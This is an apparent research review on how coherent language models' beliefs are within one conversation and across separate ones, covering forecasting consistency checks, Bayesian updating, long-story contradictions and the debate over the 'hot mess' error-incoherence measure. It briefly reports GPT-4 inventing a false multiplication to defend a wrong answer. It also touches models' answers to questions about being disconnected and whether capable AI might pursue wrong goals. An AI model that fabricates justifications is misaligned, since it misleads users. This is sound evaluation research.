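The reversal curse seems to fail this last test. Someone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can usually name her when asked who directed it. The fine-tuned GPT-3 model almost never could, and no mixture of people who know the fact would fail that often.

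## Coherence within one context and across contexts

A witness could make up a new story for each interview, stick to it until the interview ends, and then forget it. He might tell one detective on Monday that the getaway car was red and another on Tuesday that it was blue. Each transcript would be consistent, so the detectives could catch him only by comparing notes.

A language model can behave like this witness because its two kinds of coherence have different sources. Within a context, the model can read what it has already written and make later statements match. Separate contexts share only the model's weights and any text their prompts have in common. If the weights strongly favor one answer, as they do for the capital of France, the model will give it in nearly every conversation. Otherwise, the model may start with different answers in different conversations and then stay consistent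 with each one.

Graham and colleagues asked several models each of 175 questions 20 times, in separate conversations. In an extreme case, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of its identity when asked "Who are you?", while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Standard chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. However, this is an easy test of coherence across contexts, because the wording never changed and the questions were short and clear. A model could pass it and still give conflicting answers to different questions about the same fact.

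### Consistency with an earlier mistake

A model that stays consistent with its earlier statements will also stay consistent with the wrong ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When the researchers asked it separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no.

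Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims in its own explanations when shown them in a new session, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. The explanations were consistent with the answers they followed, but this made them inconsistent with what the same model would say in other contexts.

Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed many of the errors. But when they still answered wrongly, their reasoning contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time. Both models are old, and many later ones reason before they answer, so the problem is probably less common now.

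In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its first answer affects whether a model changes it. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, with or without advice that supposedly came from another model. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the model was shown its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it.

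The weights and the question were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from seeing the answer. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same bias. Despite this bias, the models gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify.

### Contradictions in long texts

A model can fail to detect a conflict with an earlier statement even when that statement is in its context. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which models received contradictory descriptions of where fictional places lie. The models had to work out how two of the places were related or point out that the descriptions conflicted. GPT-4o detected the conflict 15% of the time, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini detected it 58% and 99% of the time, respectively.

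In a long answer, a model also has to keep track of all its own earlier statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) defines a contradiction as two incompatible claims about the same thing under the same conditions, with neither withdrawn. For example, a response contradicts itself if it identifies an artifact as one type of bronze vessel and then gives another type as its final answer, unless it openly corrects the first identification.

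Fiction is a good test of within-context coherence because nothing in a model's weights determines the eye color of a character it has just invented. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had o4-mini search the stories for inconsistencies. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52 per 10,000 words, and the open model MiniMax-M1 made 3.4. These counts include some changes of tone and style, which aren't contradictions.

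The counts also miss many errors. When the researchers planted 1,000 inconsistencies in other stories, the checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it did equally well on the ordinary stories, the true rates would be about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional novelists who read the stories with planted errors found only 17% of those errors, so readers would probably overlook most contradictions in a text of this length.

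Errors increased roughly in proportion to the length of the story. Doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the pairs that could conflict, so if errors only double, the rate of conflict per pair has halved. *ConWriter* (2026) even found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long, but warns that when errors are few, the rate can fall just because the text is longer.

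The distance between conflicting statements suggests that models lose track of details. Contradictions about time or place came, on average, about 30% of a story's length after the original fact, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Confusions about who was narrating came only 5% away. Two models examined more closely were also less certain about the next word in passages with errors than in the rest of the text.

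A text can also appear coherent only because the model wrote each sentence once, so readers don't see the conflicting sentence it might have written in the same place. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to look for these hidden conflicts in factual writing. The tester has the model write a second sentence for the same place in the text and checks whether it contradicts the first.

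### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested models' coherence across contexts by looking for one hidden number behind each model's answers. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be werewolves in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. In three prompts, they estimated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a rating. In the other 13, they made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

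One of the decision prompts gave no further instructions, and the other 12 described each of four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to test the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A model that chooses the option with the best expected result should say yes to all three whenever it puts the probability of disease above 20%.

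For a model with a degree of belief z about a case, Smolin and Wilder described the chance of a yes to decision prompt j as

logit Pr(yes to prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the log-odds, ln[z / (1 − z)]. They required βⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β, but all of them share z. After estimating these numbers from one set of cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred z from the three answers about likelihood, and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions.

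For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Weak models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

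Smolin and Wilder also estimated the belief at which each model switched from no to yes and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. They illustrate the results with three models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't framed as a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which also switched closest to the thresholds in the prompts.

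The fitted values of α and β can hide contradictions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to order a test when the chance of disease is 20% or higher. If the model gives a patient a 40% chance but refuses the test, its two answers conflict. But if it refuses the test for every patient below 60% and orders it for the rest, the fitted formula will place that prompt's switching point at 60%, and z will predict every decision perfectly. Comparing switching points can reveal the conflict even though the concordance score is high.

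Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test that left less room for such adjustments. They used one α and one β for all the prompts, measured each belief relative to the instructed threshold, and predicted decisions in a framing or an area they had not used to fit the formula. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weak ones. This is better evidence that the strong models' answers agree in meaning as well as in order.

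The results still cover only one event at a time, so a model could do well here and contradict itself about how two events are related. They also don't show that the model stores a belief about each case, because every prompt contained the case's details and the model could reach the same judgment afresh each time. That judgment could be a bad one, since a model that assessed patients by age alone would be very predictable.

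Smolin and Wilder discarded any case in which at least one of the 16 answers was unreadable, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. If unreadable answers tend to come from confusing cases, discarding those cases could make a model look more coherent than it is. The model's decisions were also single-shot, so it did not have to maintain a belief over a long task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses the term "belief shift" for a change in a model's answers or actions after it accumulates context, whether from attempts to persuade it or from ordinary reading.

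### How much the reasoning determines

A model can reason differently about the same patient on different attempts. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each area.

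About half the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from which reasoning it had already written. This share would be close to zero if the reasoning had no effect and one if it completely determined the answer. The share doesn't measure how much the average answers differed between pieces of reasoning. It would be one half if those averages typically differed from the case's overall average by 0.05 and individual answers typically differed from the average for their reasoning by 0.05, but it would also be one half if both differences were 0.005.

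In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. They then predicted the models' decisions from their likelihood answers, and vice versa, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both answers followed the same reasoning, but they were usually still useful when the reasoning differed. The models' answers therefore agreed broadly across different pieces of reasoning but varied in the details.

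The experiment shows that two instances with the same weights and evidence can reach different conclusions, but it cannot settle whether each instance is a separate believer. Agreement between two answers is therefore weaker evidence of a stable belief when the answers share reasoning than when they come from separate attempts. Neither model was among the strongest available in 2026, and the results may differ for models that reason more reliably.

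### Asking together and asking apart

If models can match their answers to text they have already written, asking related questions together should remove some contradictions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, such as whether it would fall within a certain range. They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

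In one example, the model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. By splitting a dollar of stakes equally among bets on the two smaller ranges and a bet against the combined one, a trader would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did. When the researchers asked each question in a separate session, the average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar of stakes.

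| How Andrews and Sarkar asked about the 14 events | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| One event per session | The baseline, about 0.2 cents per dollar |
| An event and its complement together | Lower |
| Two events with a weaker logical connection together | Higher |
| All 14 events together | Almost zero, about what rounding would cause |

The model became more coherent when its context included the questions that constrained its answers. Pairing weakly related questions made it less coherent. Random variation explains little of the incoherence across separate sessions, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, and these stable answers conflicted with each other. Potash likewise found coherence violations that persisted across rewordings in four of seven frontier models.

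Asking related questions together does not make every system more coherent. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities for the questions it is given instead of writing text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked it ten related questions about each of 160 items, such as whether a label applied to a passage and whether it did not. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by 0.064 on average, whether the questions came in one request or in ten. Combining the questions in one request changed its answers no more than repeating the same request did.

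One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS-120B can compare the questions as it reasons and read its earlier answers as it writes later ones, while Jev may answer each question without using the others. This is uncertain because Jev's design isn't public, but it would fit the evidence that coherence within a context depends on what a model can read there.

Jev also shows that making probabilities coherent within one question does not guarantee that they are coherent across questions. When it chose among three labels in a single multiple-choice question, its probabilities had to sum to 1. When the researchers asked about the same labels in separate yes-or-no questions, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and the probability of a given label differed between the two formats by about 0.09.

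## Measured coherence as models grow more capable

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that coherence grows with capability, but only for questions about one event at a time. Other researchers have asked weaker and stronger models about several related events, or measured how the models revise their beliefs, and the results depend heavily on what they tested.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In an early comparison, Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 sets of related forecasting questions. In one set, they asked whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and then whether they will hold half or fewer. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs to reduce random variation. They scored each inconsistency between answers from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

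| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on three of the checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated checks could still expose failures in far more capable models.

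The result for Bayes' rule is weak evidence for that conclusion. The test used only 51 sets of questions, and failures fell from 35 to 30. A difference this small could be due to chance, but chance could also have hidden a larger improvement.

The failure rates for different checks aren't comparable. On the negation check, a violation is strong if the probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. On Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong. For example, a model fails if its answers imply a 0.30 probability that both events happen when calculated one way and 0.25 when calculated the other. The high failure rates on Bayes' rule therefore partly reflect a stricter standard.

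Fluri and colleagues also tried telling the models to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The last figure matches GPT-3.5-turbo's rate without the instruction, so changing the prompt made as much difference on Bayes' rule as changing the model. The mixed results show that a model can improve on one check without becoming more coherent in general.

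### Consistency and accuracy among forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more accurate forecasters are also more consistent. They used ten checks and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. To calculate it, imagine a market that opens with the model's forecasts as its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of a and its negation a probability of b, the largest guaranteed profit is

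−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The profit is zero when a + b = 1. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about 1 cent whatever happens. If the answers are 0.89 and 0.01, their sum is also 0.1 away from 1, but the trader earns about 6 cents.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, on questions from forecasting websites and news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers could calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. They then measured how closely violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means that forecasters with larger violations also made larger errors.

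| Check | Correlation with error, website questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on the conditional probability check, which requires Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) to equal Pr(A and B), correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, but scores on other checks did not. On the news questions, for example, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, more accurate.

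The results also depend on how the researchers measured violations. Their second measure compares a model with an imaginary forecaster who samples many possible worlds and reports how often the event happens in them. With this measure, the correlation for total probability on the website questions was 0.77 instead of 0.20.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that the pattern may not hold for future ones. General capability could also explain much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy by improving both. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined.

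In an experiment with GPT-4o mini, making forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Software asked the model a set of related questions, treated its answers as prices, calculated where a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would move them, and used the new price as the forecast. This reduced violations of the consistency checks that the software targeted, but did not reliably improve performance on other checks. The result is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a more accurate coherent alternative, because the guaranteed improvement can be tiny.

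OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 were enough to fail this check but would not have been a strong violation in the earlier study, so these rates don't show that o1-mini was less coherent than GPT-4 had been a year earlier.

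### Updating on evidence

A clearer trend appears in how models revise their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a new sentence changes a model's expectations about what comes next. In one example, a speaker mentions preferring "social observers" before naming a favorite author, either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. If the model considers an Austen reader three times as likely as a Shakespeare reader to say this, the sentence should triple the model's odds that the speaker will name Austen.

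In general, for two options c₁ and c₂ and new evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

ln[Pr(c₁ given x) / Pr(c₂ given x)] − ln[Pr(c₁) / Pr(c₂)] = ln[Pr(x given c₁) / Pr(x given c₂)].

The left side is how much the model's probabilities change, and the right side is how much they should change, given the probabilities it assigns to the evidence. The researchers calculated both sides from the probabilities the model gave to the relevant words in separate contexts. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases in ten subject areas.

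The researchers tested models from five families, all of them only pretrained and none with more than 15 billion parameters. The coefficient was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. Larger models also scored higher within each family, except that the largest GPT-2 model scored lower than the second largest. Models with a higher coefficient did better on all six benchmarks, although two of those relationships were weak enough to be due to chance.

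However, a model can get a high coefficient without updating by the right amount. If it always changed its log-odds by half as much as it should, its coefficient would be a perfect 1. All the models updated too little. For the largest Qwen model, an increase of 1 in the expected update raised the actual update by only 0.48 on average, and about a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction.

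Pretraining may encourage this kind of coherence directly. Some people name their favorite author before explaining what they like to read, and others explain first. A model that learns to predict both kinds of text will tend to connect the author and the explanation in both directions.

Imran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 showed little improvement on Bayes' rule in the 2023 study because that study scored models by the size of their errors, which may penalize more confident forecasts. This is plausible, because a model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies Bayes' rule, and a model that makes bolder forecasts has more ways to violate it. It remains a hypothesis, since the two studies also used different models and questions.

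A model can also get better at updating its beliefs without getting better at using them. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave evidence to seven models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, over several turns of a conversation. Larger models were better at accumulating the evidence and inferring the hidden facts behind it, and their updates sometimes matched Bayes' rule. But their predictions of outcomes that depended on those facts did not reliably improve.

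In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) introduce another measure of whether a model's probabilistic beliefs are consistent with each other. They focus on fields such as medicine and law, where the evidence often leaves more than one answer open, and propose using the measure to diagnose faults in systems that rely on language models to draw inferences. Their conclusion, stated in the title, is compatible with the trend in the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, because larger models can update more consistently than smaller ones and still fall well short of Bayes' rule.

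### Fewer answers, fewer contradictions

A model can also avoid contradictions by rarely answering yes. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) tested small models on 204 logic problems, each with premises and a possible conclusion. They asked each model whether the premises entail the conclusion and, separately, whether they entail its negation. Consistent premises cannot entail both, so the probabilities of the two yes answers should not sum to more than 1. But both answers can correctly be no, because the premises may entail neither.

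The researchers also recorded how often a model committed to an answer, meaning that it clearly favored either the conclusion or its negation.

| Model | Parameters | Problems with a violation | Problems with a commitment | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 46.1% | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 6.4% | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 82.1% | 56.9% | 35.8% |
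| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 36.7% | 39.6% | 34.4% |

In both pairs, the larger model contradicted itself far less often but was no more accurate. The larger Qwen model avoided contradictions mainly by giving both yes answers a low probability, whether the conclusion was true, false or left open by the premises. Judged only by how often it contradicted itself, it would have ranked first among the six models tested on these problems.

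Mohammad and Hasan call this behavior abstention, but "No, the premises do not entail this" is a definite claim, and on most of the problems one of the model's two noes was wrong. Its answers passed the check because it was biased towards no on both questions.

The study has several weaknesses. Part of the trade-off between commitment and contradiction follows from the definitions, because there can be no violation when the two probabilities of yes sum to 1 or less. It tests only small models. Some of its figures are also inconsistent, since the larger Qwen model's reported accuracy implies 78 correct answers but the paper's other figures allow at most 74. Even so, the comparison shows that a falling rate of contradiction isn't evidence of better reasoning unless the model also continues to give correct, informative answers.

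### Small distances from coherence

Whether a model counts as coherent also depends on how much error the test allows. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They trained probes to estimate, from a model's internal states, the probabilities that it treats a statement as true, false or neither, instead of asking the model for probabilities. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

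The researchers applied the probes to a statement P, to another statement x that the model did not reject, and to the conditional "Given x, P". This gave three probabilities for each, or nine in total. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent.

That standard is extremely strict. If a model gives x no chance of being false, for example, the rules require "Given x, P" to have exactly the same three probabilities as P. Almost any measurement error will break such a rule, even if the model's beliefs are coherent.

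The researchers therefore also calculated the smallest adjustment that would make all nine probabilities coherent. For the median model, the typical adjustment to each probability was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Some of this incoherence may come from the probes, because a simpler probe found more of it. Cities may also have been an easier test because their locations are clear-cut. Li and colleagues point out that a system that gives probabilities near 0 or 1 has little room for violations on this scale.

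The study mainly examines the stability of beliefs. A belief is stable if it remains probable enough to count as a belief when the model assumes other statements that it does not reject. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between stability and model size. This result doesn't show how close larger models are to coherence, because a stable belief may not cohere with the model's other beliefs. The researchers also note that a wrong judgment that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable.

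### What differs besides capability

Researchers also disagree about whether preferences become more coherent with scale. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that larger models have more coherent preferences, with fewer circular ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this claim with 100 ladders, each made up of seven outcomes ordered from worst to best. Models compared every outcome with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose a better outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, mini and standard models met this condition for 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of ladder-alternative pairs. Mini also did best with reasoning turned on. The test is strict, because a model fails if it chooses a better outcome even slightly less often than a worse one anywhere on the ladder. But a model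 that chose all seven outcomes equally often would pass, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, changed its choices little between the bottom and top of the ladders.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are hard to interpret because developers usually change the training data and methods as well. For example, Ajayi and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model more coherent than the larger one. In the study of belief updating, a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters had a coefficient of 0.66, almost as high as the 0.68 of a Pythia model with 12 billion, so other differences between the two families must have nearly made up for the tenfold difference in size. The comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 is even harder to interpret, because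 OpenAI has not published the details of how the two models differ.

The method for obtaining a model's probabilities can matter as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a question and its negation. The probabilities of "yes" for the two should add up to 1. When they used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the totals were off by 0.293 on average. When they asked it to write down its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122.

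Which of two systems ranks as more coherent can depend on the statistic. Qwen's written probabilities summed to more than 0.1 above or below 1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, so Qwen was more coherent by that measure. But when Qwen's totals were off, they were off by more, so its average violation was almost twice Jev's 0.064.

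Easy checks also stop distinguishing between models once most models pass them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. A more capable model could hardly improve on that result, but it might still do much better or worse on harder checks. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence was greater among events with richer logical relationships, and that irrelevant details in the context could increase incoherence tenfold.

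A fairer test of the effect of capability would give models from one family the same mixture of easy and hard checks, obtain their probabilities in the same way, and record their accuracy. It would also allow for differences in confidence, as Li and colleagues did by comparing Jev and Qwen on pairs to which both gave similar probabilities. Jev remained more coherent than Qwen's next-word probabilities. Capability may explain only part of the variation in coherence. Potash found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among seven frontier models.

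## What longer reasoning does to coherence

Developers can make a model more capable without making it larger by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. This could make its answers more coherent, because reasoning can connect a question to related ones. For example, a model that answers immediately might give a team a 0.3 chance of winning a tournament. A model that reasons first might estimate a 0.4 chance that the team reaches the final and a 0.5 chance of winning the final if it gets there, then multiply them to get 0.2. If it would give the same two estimates in separate conversations, all three answers are consistent. It can also detect a conflict between one step of its reasoning and an earlier one, and go back to revise.

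But each attempt produces a new chain of reasoning, and a small early difference can change the rest of it. Another attempt might start with a 0.6 chance of reaching the final and arrive at 0.3. Longer chains also have more opportunities to go wrong. If each step has a 2% chance of sending a chain down a wrong path, 64% of chains will have gone wrong after 50 steps. If a model on a wrong path has a 20% chance at each step of correcting itself, only about 9% of chains will be on a wrong path at any time. The effect of longer reasoning therefore depends on how well models correct themselves.

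### How much errors vary between attempts

Hägele and colleagues measured how a model's mistakes vary when it attempts the same task many times. They split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. In these terms, error-incoherence is

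Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and we count yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that always answers no has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers yes eight times out of ten has an average answer of 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, which gives an error of 0.20 and an error-incoherence of 0.8. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first but has a much higher error-incoherence.

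When every answer is either right or wrong, error-incoherence over a set of questions is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake would disappear if the model tried the same question again. On questions with several wrong options, it also rises when the model varies which wrong option it chooses.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

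| Task | What the models had to do | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) or many academic subjects (MMLU) | The probabilities that each attempt gave to the options |
| SWE-bench | Fix 500 reported problems in software | Which tests the new code passed |
| Safety questions | Respond to questions about, for example, being disconnected | The option chosen, or the content of a free answer |
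| Synthetic optimizer | Find the lowest point of a function | How far from that point each run ended |

### Longer chains and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Errors varied more on questions with longer reasoning and on software tasks where models took more actions. In one extreme case, when asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker than it looks because the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

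Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a commenter on LessWrong considered the pattern obvious. But those mistakes need not be more variable. A model that made the same mistakes every time would get many hard questions wrong and still have an error-incoherence near 0.

Difficulty could still explain the pattern if hard questions cause both long reasoning and scattered answers. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison is also inconclusive. A long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, so the question itself might cause longer attempts to scatter more, whichever model answers it.

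It's also possible that the uncertainty comes first. A model that runs into conflicting considerations may keep reasoning because it has not found a clear answer. Long reasoning would then be a symptom of the variation rather than its cause.

The results for reasoning budgets, settings that let users allow a model more or less reasoning, support this explanation. Larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, while improving accuracy. They should have increased error-incoherence if length itself made answers scatter. However, this reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts, and companies don't publish how their budgets work.

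Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. On GPQA, its frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence, the opposite of what one would expect if each "Wait" marked a successful correction. This could also happen if models write "Wait" most often when their reasoning is already going wrong.

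### What averaging removes

A simpler way to reduce variation is to ask several times and average the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. In the earlier example, with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 16 would reduce error-incoherence to 0.2. Averaging works for forecasts, but a system that acts in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

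Averaging also shows how variance is related to contradiction. Suppose a tester asks about an event and its negation in separate conversations. The model's answers a and b vary between attempts, with averages ā and b̄. The average squared violation of the negation check is

(ā + b̄ − 1)² + Var(a) + Var(b).

The first term is persistent incoherence, and the other two come from variation between attempts. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5 and each answer typically differs from its average by 0.1, the total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. Averaging 16 answers to each question reduces the total to about 0.011, but further averaging cannot bring it below 0.01.

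Error-incoherence does not measure the first term. A model that always answers 0.6 and 0.5 has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0, but it contradicts itself every time. Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, comes close to this case. When Li and colleagues repeated their questions, its answers changed only slightly, but its violations of the negation check were about five times as large as a coherent system with the same variation would show.

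High variance is also compatible with coherence inside each conversation, as with the witness who sticks to a new story in each interview.

### Larger models and the dispute over the measure

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. Two other families of open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, showed the same tendency on the hardest questions, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

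The transformers in the optimizer experiment had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Larger ones ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence increased. The software always chose each model's most likely next token, so the variation came from 4,096 different starting points.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by LessWrong user RobertM, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is nearly perfect, but it scores as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

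RobertM also argues that most of the results on size point the other way. In most experiments, error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. He accepts that the optimizer experiment is an exception, but argues that its small models failed because they lacked ability, so their failures are little evidence about whether a far more capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

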